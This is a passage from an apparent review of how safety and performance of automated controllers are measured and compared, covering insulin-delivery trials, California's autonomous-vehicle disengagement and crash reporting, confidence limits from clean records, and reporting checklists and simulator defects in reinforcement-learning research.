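The trials differed in sensor brand as well as in patients, and both Battelino and colleagues and Di Molfetta and colleagues advise caution when comparing results across brands. For example, CamAPS FX has the highest adjusted time in range among younger people, but also by far the most time below 70, at 9.1%, more than twice the consensus limit. Taken literally, these figures would make it both the best system on the main measure and the most dangerous. Di Molfetta and colleagues attribute the lows to unusually high starting levels in two trials and, in at least one of them, to a sensor that overestimated time spent low.

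HbA1c comes from a blood test, so it doesn't depend on the sensor. Among adults, the MiniMed 780G and Omnipod 5 differ by 11 points in time in range, yet their average HbA1c at the end of the trials was almost the same (7.1% and 7.2%). This is a good reason not to treat the 11 points as a difference between dosing algorithms, but it doesn't prove that the sensors caused the gap, because the averages don't all come from the same trials.

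The strength of the control treatment can also affect the results, so Di Molfetta and colleagues pooled only the people who used automated systems and ignored the control groups. This meant comparing people who had not been randomly assigned to one system or another, except in the single trial that compared two of the systems directly.

Pooling the difference from the control group keeps the benefit of random assignment, but the result depends on what the control group received. According to *Study Design and Data Analysis of Artificial Pancreas Device Systems*, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends comparing new systems with a pump that has a glucose sensor but no automated dosing. The same algorithm would probably show a larger improvement over standard therapy, which in some trials can mean daily injections.

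Ranking systems by improvement and by final time in range can give opposite orders. In the dialysis trial, time in range was 52.8% with automation and 37.7% without it, a gain of 15.1 points. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven trials of Control-IQ and finds a gain of 11.75 points. The dialysis system has the larger gain, but Control-IQ has a much higher final time in range, about 72% in adults. Neither order shows which algorithm doses better, because the patients had different types of diabetes and the dialysis patients started from much worse control. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pools ten trials and finds a gain of 22 points, almost twice the Control-IQ figure. The same problem applies here, so the larger gain doesn't show that automation suits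 Type 2 patients better.

Meals also affect the comparison. Di Molfetta and colleagues excluded trials that deliberately challenged the system with special meals or exercise, because such conditions may not reflect normal use. In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, the controller knows the next scheduled meal in advance and can recommend extra food when glucose is low. With the shield, CPO kept simulated Type 2 patients with a pump in range 95% of the time, compared with 71% for real adults with Type 1 diabetes on commercial systems. Both percentages use the same glucose limits, but the simulated controller had an easier task.

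A trustworthy ranking would require trials that randomly assign similar people to different systems, with the same brand of sensor and the same rules for announcing meals in every group. Shared measures make such trials easier to design and combine. Researchers can also calculate in advance how many participants they need, using 3 points as the smallest difference between groups that matters.

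## California's disengagement reports and their replacement

Shared measures let diabetes researchers pool their trials, but they didn't make the results of companies testing self-driving cars in California comparable. For more than a decade, these companies had to report each year how many miles their cars had driven in autonomous mode and how often the cars had "disengaged", which usually meant that a test driver took over. Journalists and analysts ranked the companies by the ratio of the two numbers. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished the reports.

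### A count without a matching denominator

The old rule, California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For a car without a driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. For each disengagement, the company had to report the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who or what had initiated it.

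Miles per disengagement is an appealing measure because the reports were public, they gave every company's disengagement count and mileage, and the ratio seemed to show how often a human had to take over. The rates below come from two news pages, techyes.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report 2018* and thevergetoday.pages.dev's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*.

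| Company | Year | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 2018 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| Nuro | 2018 | 0.97 | about 1,030 |
| Pony.ai | 2018 | 0.98 | about 1,020 |
| Cruise | 2019 | 0.082 | 12,221 |

Chance alone can't explain differences this large. Cruise had 68 disengagements in 831,040 miles. Allowing for random variation in that count, its true rate was probably between about one per 9,600 miles and one per 15,700. But company practice, routes and the purpose of the tests also affect the rate, and the reports don't let readers separate these effects from the quality of the driving.

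Tesla is the clearest example of how company practice affects the reports. It reported no autonomous miles, and so had no disengagement rate, because it collected data from customers' cars during ordinary driving instead. Cruise reported 68 disengagements in 2019, 43 in the first half of the year and 25 in the second. Its software may have improved, but it may also have changed its routes or told its drivers to intervene less readily.

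The rule required companies to give the type of road for each disengagement but to break down mileage only by car and month, so readers couldn't calculate the effect of routes. They could count Cruise's freeway disengagements, for example, but couldn't divide them by its freeway miles. If two companies tested identical cars that needed 0.05 takeovers per 1,000 miles in the suburbs and 0.5 downtown, the one that drove 90% of its miles in the suburbs would report a rate of 0.095, and the one that drove 90% downtown would report 0.455, almost five times as high.

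The reports didn't include the purpose of the tests. A company looking for weaknesses sends its cars where they are likely to fail, while one rehearsing a demonstration drives routes the car already handles. Ranking companies by disengagement rate favours the second. It also favours companies whose drivers wait longer before taking over, which is a bad incentive for people supervising experimental cars.

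The last of these reports covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The DMV warned there that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. They left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states and all commercial service, and the commercial mileage had become very large. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove 61.5 million miles from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers aboard. Almost half of the test miles in the final report were also driverless, so "disengagement" covered both a driver's decision to take the wheel and the shutdown of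 an empty car.

### The regulator's later description

When the California DMV explained why it dropped the measure, it described the reporting requirement as broader than it was. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, and that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The text of the rule did not require a report when, for example, a driver switched the system off to go to lunch.

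Precautionary takeovers are harder to classify. A driver who brakes because a cyclist might swerve can't know whether safety required it. If only two of a driver's ten takeovers were necessary, one company could report two disengagements and another all ten, and both could defend their reading of the rule. The move away from disengagement reports also followed lobbying. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that commenters wanted to replace disengagements so that companies would not have to over-report routine deactivations.

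The criticism of the old counts is fair, but the replacement may omit important takeovers caused by a controller's bad decisions. Companies now report a takeover only if it responds to a "system failure", meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. A learned controller can make a terrible decision while every component is working as designed. The old rule clearly covered a case where the controller steers towards a closed lane and the driver grabs the wheel, because safe operation required the takeover. Under the new rule, whether that case counts as a system failure depends on how broadly a company reads "degradation". The DMV could have kept such takeovers in the reports and asked companies to list them separately from precautionary ones.

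### What companies report now

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who reports what under each permit.

| Measure | What counts | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
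| System failure | a person takes over because of a malfunction or degradation | monthly | no | quarterly, only for cars that need a driver on standby |
| Immobilisation | a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it | no | monthly | quarterly |
| Hard braking | the car loses at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | monthly | monthly | no |
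| Mileage | miles travelled | monthly | monthly | quarterly |
| Collisions | as in federal reports | yes | yes | yes |

Police can also issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours.

All of these requirements are in force. Collision reporting began immediately, police notices began on 1 July, monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. As of early December 2026, the DMV appears not to have published any data from these reports. The disengagement series ends in November 2025, so takeovers between then and the start of the new reports may never appear in either series.

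### What the new measures can compare

The most promising comparison is between driverless fleets in the same city. Companies must report how long each immobilised car stood, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at once. Combined with mileage from the same streets, these reports would give a useful rate and capture events that crash counts miss. For example, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that stood on a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it without crashing, until someone towed it away.

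Immobilisations are only some of the cases in which a driverless car uses its fallback. A car that pulls over to the kerb after a fault doesn't count as immobilised, and neither does one that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives on by itself. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The Assembly's briefing says that the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot. Many of those stops might therefore not have counted as immobilisations, although emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

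Hard braking is more difficult to interpret because it can prevent a crash or cause one, as with the simulated cruise-control car's needless full braking. The briefing cites a study in which 58% of the self-driving crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. Companies must state what kind of object triggered the braking, which should help readers distinguish braking for a child from braking for a plastic bag. But the 35-mph threshold creates the same denominator problem, because a company that tests mostly on slower streets will report few events per mile however its cars brake, unless readers can separate out the miles on faster roads.

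The form for system failures, California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, has fields for the permit type, date, time, location and cause. It lists nine causes, including software, hardware, weather and construction. Companies can tick more than one, so the totals by cause may exceed the number of failures. The form has no field for the software version or the severity of the failure. It also has no field for whether the car or the driver noticed the failure first, which companies had to state for disengagements.

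The measures also change when a company moves from driverless testing to commercial service. It stops reporting hard braking, so nobody can use these reports to check whether its cars brake hard more often with paying passengers than they did in testing.

### Federal crash reports and their missing miles

A crash has a clearer definition than a takeover. Since 2021, the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds of its automation shutting down. The shutdown caused the crash, but a rule that counted only crashes with the system switched on would have missed it.

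The Assembly's briefing reports 927 crashes in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. California had 1,352 crashes, Arizona 435 and Texas 237. These figures are a poor measure of safety in the three states, because NHTSA does not collect the corresponding mileage. WHDH's *NHTSA releases Tesla Autopilot data as scrutiny mounts* made the same point about the first data release, in which two of the systems with the most crashes were also among the most widely used.

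Missing mileage is an example of missing exposure, where exposure means the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems with the federal data. Early reports can be incomplete or unverified, several reports can describe one crash, and some companies learn of more crashes than others. A company whose cars transmit data constantly will learn of a scraped bumper that another company would miss, so its safety record will look worse.

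Before the 2026 rules, the state's own crash reports had larger gaps, because companies in commercial service did not have to file them. According to The Frisc, Waymo's DMV reports omit a six-car pile-up involving a Waymo that killed a man and his dog in San Francisco in January 2025. The new rules require crash reports under every permit, in the federal format, even if the federal order lapses.

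Mileage from other sources can be used to calculate crash rates, but which miles to count depends on the question. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports data from another California regulator showing 1,528,823 Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, with nearly half of all miles driven empty. Waymo's crash rate per mile with a passenger is therefore almost twice its rate per mile driven. Empty cars can also hit pedestrians, so all miles count when measuring the risk to pedestrians.

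### Matching robotaxis with human drivers

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues published the RAVE checklist in 2025 for studies that compare past crashes of automated and human-driven cars. According to Lin and colleagues' summary of it, such studies should use matching definitions of crashes and exposure, and account for geography, road type, operating conditions, and the places and conditions the system is designed for.

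Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles in a city's suburbs and six times downtown, and do 30% of their driving downtown. They average 3.2 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that drives 80% of its miles downtown crashes four times per million miles, which is 25% above the human average. But humans driving the fleet's mix of roads would crash 5.2 times per million miles, so the fleet's crash rate is 23% lower than the human rate for the same mix.

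The latest independent comparison, from July 2026, is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million autonomous miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That implies about 64 Waymo crashes. With chance variation in a count of 64, the 68% reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

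A poor match between the two sets of miles could still explain Waymo's apparent safety advantage over human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The advantage also may not hold everywhere, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception.

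Waymo's own comparison, from September 2026, covers far more driving. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%. If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and Waymo had about 185. The 82% and the IIHS's 68% don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and may count different kinds of crash.

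### Operational design domains

A crash rate applies only to the operational design domain (the roads, weather, hours and other conditions the cars are intended for) in which it was measured. California requires companies to declare this domain and, under California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside it.

California's new rules in effect require a company to announce a change of domain before it happens and test for it. According to *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, the rules list seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, from the level of automation to the days of operation. For an ordinary car already in commercial service, moving to a new domain requires at least 25,000 more test miles in that domain.

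But conditions can also change within a declared domain. Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. In November 2026 the DMV barred it from California's freeways after its cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

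This is consistent with the favourable averages. If construction zones made up 0.1% of Waymo's 271 million miles, and its cars had injury crashes there at ten times the human rate, the zones would add only about ten crashes to the 185, and the overall reduction would still be about 81%. A regulator deciding whether to allow freeway driving needs the crash rate on freeways, and preferably the rate in freeway construction zones.

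### An evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues argue that many such misreadings arise because a regulator collects data to monitor companies and others use the same data to rank them. They propose an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect a measurement with a claim. An evaluator should start with the claim and ask what evidence it needs, instead of starting with the available data. The contract covers five possible mismatches, which the disengagement reports illustrate.

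| Mismatch | What the contract must state | Problem in the disengagement reports |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | what ability the claim is about, and why the counted event represents it | a takeover can reflect a bad car or a cautious driver |
| Exposure | the opportunities for failure | no mileage by type of road |
| Domain | the conditions to which the claim applies | each company chose its own roads |
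| Capture | how events enter the data | companies judged which takeovers safety required |
| Governance | who controls the data and the choice of comparison | companies filed their own figures |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. Only the operator has complete mileage and sensor records, so the people best able to measure safety also have an interest in the result. For example, three of the fifteen people who wrote the RAVE checklist also wrote an earlier comparison of Waymo with human drivers. Lin and colleagues ask for open methods, outside audits and independent replication, but they don't want to exclude operators, since rigorous evaluation would often be impossible without them.

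The proposal has limits, which Lin and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling it conceptual. It gives no test for whether an assumption is good enough, so two evaluators could complete the same contract and still disagree about whether Austin's streets match Phoenix's. It also has no separate entry for changes to the system, even though a claim about "Waymo's" crash rate over several years combines many versions of its software as if they were one driver.

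### What a clean record can prove

Even with perfect matching, rare failures need an enormous amount of exposure. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

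If all 180 episodes in the cruise-control test had been safe, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 3/180, or 1.7% per episode. Each episode lasted 50 seconds, for a total of 2.5 hours, so the limit would have been 1.2 failures per hour. These limits are too low because the episodes were not independent. Three controllers drove from the same starting states, and if each group of three counted as one trial, the limit would be 3/60, or 5%.

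The same formula works for miles. Before offering commercial service, an ordinary driverless car in California must complete at least 50,000 test miles without a driver. If it had no crashes, the upper limit on its crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS comparison. The 25,000 miles required after a change of domain would give a limit of 120 per million. The mileage can reveal only very frequent problems, but the DMV also reviews a safety case.

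Fatal crashes are far rarer. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year in roughly 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of fatal crashes is no higher than that, a fleet would need to drive 240 million miles without a fatal crash. If it has one, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and the requirement rises to about 380 million miles.

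Waymo's 271 million miles would have been just enough to show that its rate is below the national average if none of its cars had been in a fatal crash. But one was among the six vehicles in the 2025 pile-up, so the upper limit on Waymo's rate is at least 1.75 per 100 million miles, and the record can't yet show that the rate is below average. The comparison is somewhat harsh on Waymo because its count includes the pile-up regardless of who was to blame, while the national figure counts each death once however many vehicles were involved. The national average also includes rural roads where Waymo doesn't drive. The evidence on injury crashes is much stronger because there are many more of them.

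### When the software or the conditions change

The limit of $3/n$ assumes that the failure probability stays the same. A software update breaks that assumption. If a company replaced its software every 10 million miles, each version's record without a fatal crash would support a limit no lower than 30 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, 24 times the national death rate.

Earlier evidence is still useful after a minor update, but using it requires an explicit assumption about how much worse the new version could be. If engineers can justify assuming that an update at most doubles the failure rate, the old limit doubles as well. Without such an argument, adding up miles from different versions gives an average over past software, some of which is no longer in use.

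A change in conditions weakens the limit in a similar way, even when the software stays the same. Let $w_i$ be the share of the $m$ tested miles in condition $i$, and $w'_i$ the share of future miles in that condition. If the failure rate within each condition stays the same, a clean record gives the future limit

$$\lambda_{\text{future}} \le \frac{3}{m}\,\max_i \frac{w'_i}{w_i}.$$

This covers the worst case, in which all the danger lies in the condition that becomes more common. If rain rises from 2% of miles to 20%, the limit becomes ten times as high. If the cars meet a condition absent from the tests, such as snow, $w_i$ is zero and the record gives no limit.

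Simulation could let testers assess every software version, which would be impossible if each one needed hundreds of millions of real miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simulated test that makes dangerous events, such as another car cutting in sharply, much more frequent than in real traffic, and then corrects for this when counting crashes. If a particular cut-in is 1,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

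The realism of the simulated traffic then limits the accuracy of the estimate. Liu and colleagues build the traffic for a particular operational design domain from recordings of ordinary driving. If the recordings contain no construction zones, the simulator also lacks them and cannot make them more frequent.

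## Published checklists and whether they change practice

Researchers have written several checklists of what a study should disclose, including RAVE. The checklists for learned controllers omit information that readers needed in the cases so far, most often the fallback rate. Even a complete checklist would not ensure accurate reporting, because authors can answer carelessly or be mistaken about how their test worked.

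### A checklist for models that adapt through memory

Of the published checklists, Run and Ding's nine-item list deals most directly with changing conditions. The in-context RL models they survey adapt only through their input (the context). Old experience can cause errors after conditions change, so several items concern the models' memory.

| Item | What a study should report | Change needed for a controller that updates its weights |
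|---|---|---|
| Shift specification | which component changes, when, and whether the change is abrupt, gradual or recurring | none |
| Shift observability | whether the change is signalled, partly visible, hidden, delayed or noisy | none |
| Training exposure | whether similar changes occurred in training | none |
| Context policy | what the model stores, retrieves, compresses, forgets and resets | describe the stored experience and the learning rate |
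| Budget | context length, retrievals, memory, response time, computation | replace context length with the number of weight updates |
| Baselines | versions of the model with more or less memory | use the equivalents described below |
| Lifecycle curves | return or regret before the change, just after it, during recovery and when old conditions return | none |
| Ablations | effects of removing new evidence, and of adding, reordering or lengthening old evidence | alter the stored experience instead |
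| Uncertainty | variation across change schedules, task orders and frequencies of change | add variation between training runs |

The baselines are versions of the same model that differ only in what information they can retain. Suppose a delivery robot has been driving on dry floors, which then become wet.

- No-context: The robot gets only its current measurements. If it does as well as the full version, the full version is coping through general robustness and isn't adapting.
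- Recent-only: The robot gets only its last few minutes of driving. If this version does better than one with a longer memory, the older memories are doing harm.
- Oracle-change-point: The experimenters delete everything from before the floor became wet. This version's lead over the full one is the value of knowing when to forget.
- Stale-retrieval: The experimenters supply memories of dry floors. The resulting loss measures how badly old experience can mislead the robot.

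The list also includes a version that keeps the full history and one that retrieves memories at random. These test whether the model's way of choosing memories is better than not choosing.

Run and Ding measure the effect of stale memories with a paired test:

$$S_{\text{stale}} = J(\text{valid}) - J(\text{valid and stale}),$$

where $J$ is the return after the change. The two contexts must be identical except for the added memories, and those memories should come from drives that went well on dry floors, because a model can easily ignore weak ones. If the robot earns 80 with wet-floor memories alone and 50 with successful dry-floor drives added, $S_{\text{stale}}$ is 30. For a safety-critical system, the same pair of runs could compare violations instead of return.

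The baselines have close equivalents for controllers that keep learning. A frozen controller replaces the no-context version, and a learner that trains only on its latest few thousand steps replaces the recent-only one. A learner that deletes its stored experience at the moment conditions change replaces the oracle. This last match is imperfect because the network's weights still carry what it learned under the old conditions, which only retraining from scratch removes.

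The checklist's largest gap is safety. Run and Ding list a changed constraint as a possible shift, but their lifecycle curves show only return or regret. A study could complete all nine items without defining a violation or reporting a cost limit, fallback rate or hours of operation. The uncertainty item also omits variation between training runs. In Coursey and colleagues' damaged-cheetah experiment, that variation left it unclear which method was safest.

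### Lists from robotics and safe RL

*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* fills part of this gap, since its minimum list includes violations and their severity. It also recommends physical measures such as the largest contact force and the energy a robot puts into whatever it touches. According to the paper, authors should describe how they tuned each method, including the number of seeds and the range of settings they searched, and keep tuning conditions separate from test conditions. It recommends repeating the measurements under controlled disturbances only "when possible", so testing under shift, which is central to the in-context list, is optional here.

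The survey's advice on combined scores is useful for any controller. Some robotics papers divide the number of safe, successful trials by the number with a violation. Suppose two robots each run 100 trials. One completes 40 safely and violates a constraint in 10, while the other completes 4 safely and violates a constraint in 1. Both score 4, although the second robot did not complete the task in 95 trials. The survey accepts such ratios for quick comparisons during tuning but recommends publishing both counts side by side in final results. It also recommends reporting results at three levels of detail: totals over all trials, variation between trials or seeds, and measurements from single episodes. CRAX's plot of PPO circling out of bounds is a useful single-episode result.

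*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023), one of two older works that approached the problem from the design side, reviewed 72 safe RL papers from 2017 to 2022 and found no general definition of risk. It recommends that papers describe risk explicitly and considers features such as its source, who or what it would harm, how severe the harm would be, and how often and when it could occur. Neither of the two newer lists requires authors to name who or what would be harmed, which is a strange omission because a cost of 1 can stand for a tilted mug or an injured pedestrian.

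*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) has a 15-item checklist for engineers building a system, with items ranging from ethical requirements and training data to the choice of a safety layer. One item is to specify how much conditions could vary while the system is in use. Publishing that range alongside the changes made in the experiment would show whether the test covered what the designers expected. Another is to record every state, action and reward so that engineers can trace failures. The items on safety layers help engineers choose between human intervention, a verified shield and a learned one, but this checklist, like the others, doesn't include a measurement of how often the chosen layer takes over.

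### Five silent defects in a charging simulator

All of these lists rely on the experimenters having run the test they describe. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, checked this for their own simulator, in which five controllers send electric cars to charging stations in Rabat and Tangier. One controller acts at random and one follows a hand-written rule. The three that learn are a DQN, a double DQN, and tabular Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table instead of a neural network.

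The simulator ran without errors and produced plausible results. The researchers audited it by comparing parts of the code that should have agreed, and found five defects.

| Defect | Comparison that exposed it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Station breakdowns and the controllers' random choices used one stream of random numbers | randomness in the simulator against randomness in the controllers | different breakdowns in all 42 pairs of runs with equal seeds |
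| A limit on the reward stayed on in a version that should have run without it | each on/off setting against everything it should control | none measured |
| The code scaled a distance twice | inputs to the reward against inputs to the controller | a detour penalty at most 1/10,000 of its intended size |
| A rejected car counted again every second | each counter against the event it should count | 9,402 rejections for 75 cars |
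| The networks received 13 inputs, but the documentation described 17 | actual inputs against documented ones | a different choice in about one decision in six |

The first defect matters for any experiment with random changes. Runs with the same seed should have had the same conditions, but the DQN used up to 64 random numbers per learning step and the random controller used one. Station breakdowns were drawn from the same stream, so they could differ between the two controllers. The number of cars on the road came from a separate stream and still matched in every pair, so a reader who checked only traffic levels would have concluded that the pairing worked.

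Because of the double scaling, the two neural-network controllers received almost no penalty for a long detour when a car finished charging, while tabular Q-learning received the full penalty. Any comparison of the neural-network controllers with tabular Q-learning therefore partly reflected their different goals.

The rejection counter went up once per second for each car that could not get a station, so 9,402 is the total number of seconds cars spent in that state rather than the number of rejections. This is about two minutes per car launched. Readers couldn't have corrected the count by dividing by a constant, because it was inflated on average by roughly 94 to 103 times in Rabat and 9 to 12.5 times in Tangier. The defect also added a penalised example to the learners' stored experience every second, which may have distorted what they learned.

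### What changed after the correction

The effects on the simulator's conclusions are less clear. Moumni and colleagues used 56 runs to repeat part of their earlier comparison of two reward designs. Half the runs used the shared stream of random numbers, and half used separate streams. The sequence of breakdowns differed in all 28 matched pairs, which confirms the mechanism. But the difference between the reward designs did not change detectably, and the smallest p-value across eight tests was 0.22.

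Those tests had almost no chance of finding an effect. Each used seven seeds and therefore seven differences, each either positive or negative. If the correction made no difference, all $2^7 = 128$ patterns of signs would be equally likely, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

$$\frac{2}{2^7} \approx 0.016.$$

After correcting for eight tests, a result needs a p-value below $0.05/8 \approx 0.006$ to be significant. Seven seeds could not have produced one that low, even with a huge effect in the same direction for every seed. Eight tests require at least nine seeds, and the 24 tests in the original comparison would have required ten. In one scenario of that comparison, the newer reward design lowered the share of completed trips from 81.2% to 78.1% ($p = 0.047$), but no drop of any size could have been significant after correcting for 24 tests. Moumni and colleagues acknowledge that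 seven pairs leave little room for a significant result, and they rightly call their results insufficient evidence.

Researchers whose study had all five defects could still complete the in-context checklist in good faith. They would report seven matched seeds, a penalty for detours and a count of rejected cars, and such a complete report would look more trustworthy. Fuller disclosure would probably have exposed two of the defects. Anyone who saw 9,402 rejections next to 75 cars would have asked questions, and anyone with the code could have counted the network's inputs. Readers could have found the other three only by looking for them in the code.

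Moumni and colleagues propose eight checks on the software itself. For example, two controllers run with the same seed must face identical breakdowns, and a car that remains rejected for many steps must raise the rejection counter by exactly one. Each check takes well under a day, far less time than repeating the experiments.

The checks have been tried on new defects once, when the researchers rebuilt their benchmark and found five more. The checks caught two. One was a wrongly formatted list of available stations that crashed the program, so somebody would have noticed it anyway. Catching the other was a real success, because cars that had finished charging never left and the stations stayed full through 585 consecutive rows of results. The checks missed three defects, including one that made the program simulate all three traffic periods when its settings specified one. Since the same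 team wrote the checks and the simulator, this trial is weak evidence of how well the checks would work elsewhere. The public archive also doesn't yet include the test code for several of the checks.

### Evidence on how authors answer

The largest studies of reporting checklists in machine learning come from conferences on language processing. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous checklists from submitted papers in *Reproducibility in NLP*. After the conferences introduced the checklist, more papers reported hyperparameters, summary statistics, efficiency and performance on validation data. This is the best evidence that a checklist can change what authors write, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the checklist's effect from a general trend towards better reporting.

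Authors also had a reason to answer "yes", because papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Some gave the same answer to every question. Only 46% said they would release their code. Reviewers rated those papers 8% higher for reproducibility, but they based the rating on their impressions and didn't run anything.

A similar pattern appears at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *From Guidelines to Practice (2026)* reports that over 75% of submissions included materials for reproducing the work when a checklist prompted authors to provide them, but that reproduction often remains difficult even with code and data. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers (2024)* describes the 2024 conference's checklist, which required authors to answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer. The organisers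 also tested a language model that helped authors compare their answers with the text of their papers. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, object that such an assistant can check whether a paper claims to report error bars, but not whether those error bars came from real runs.

The least flattering evidence is from EMNLP 2025, a language conference that published the checklists of all its accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, extracted 73,922 answers from 3,214 of them. For the 1,809 papers in the main track, they found:

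- 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or at most ten words long.
- 15.5% of checklists contradicted themselves, for instance by denying that the paper used or created any data or software and then confirming that it documented them.
- 53% of authors did not report discussing the potential risks of their work.

The first figure probably exaggerates the problem, since a five-word explanation such as "We had no human participants" can be adequate. The contradictions are more convincing evidence because they don't depend on a judgement about quality, although some may be misclicks. Extraction errors are unlikely to explain the contradictions, since a manual check of 2,911 items found only three such errors. The paper's abstract puts the contradictions at 6% of all checklists, which is inconsistent with the 15.5% in the main track and the 18.1% in the other track.

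Even this study doesn't show how many of the "yes" answers were true, though Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who claimed to have discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations. To measure accuracy properly, someone would have to compare a sample of answers with the papers, and then with the code and logs.

Medicine has used reporting checklists for much longer. CONSORT, first published in 1996, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Its 2020 extension, CONSORT-AI, adds items for trials of AI systems, such as stating which version of the algorithm was used. Much of the research on CONSORT's effect compares journals that endorse it with journals that don't, or papers published before and after a journal endorsed it. The results are as hard to interpret as those from the language conferences, because a journal that endorses a guideline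 may also have stricter editors.

The form of a checklist question probably matters. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations, but authors can meet that with padding. A field that requires a number is harder to fill in carelessly. Authors can quickly answer "yes" to "Did you report how often the fallback took over?", but to fill in "fallback steps" and "total steps" they have to look up two numbers, which readers can compare with the rest of the paper.

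### What other remedies would fix

Four other remedies each solve part of the problem.

| Remedy | Failure of comparison it removes | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmark | different tasks, changes and counting rules | results may not hold for other machines or changes |
| Mandatory code and logs | undefined or missing measures | studies still test different things |
| Independent re-runs | lucky seeds and results that nobody else can obtain | the same code repeats the same defect |
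| Domain standard | incompatible units and definitions | differences in patients, roads or equipment |

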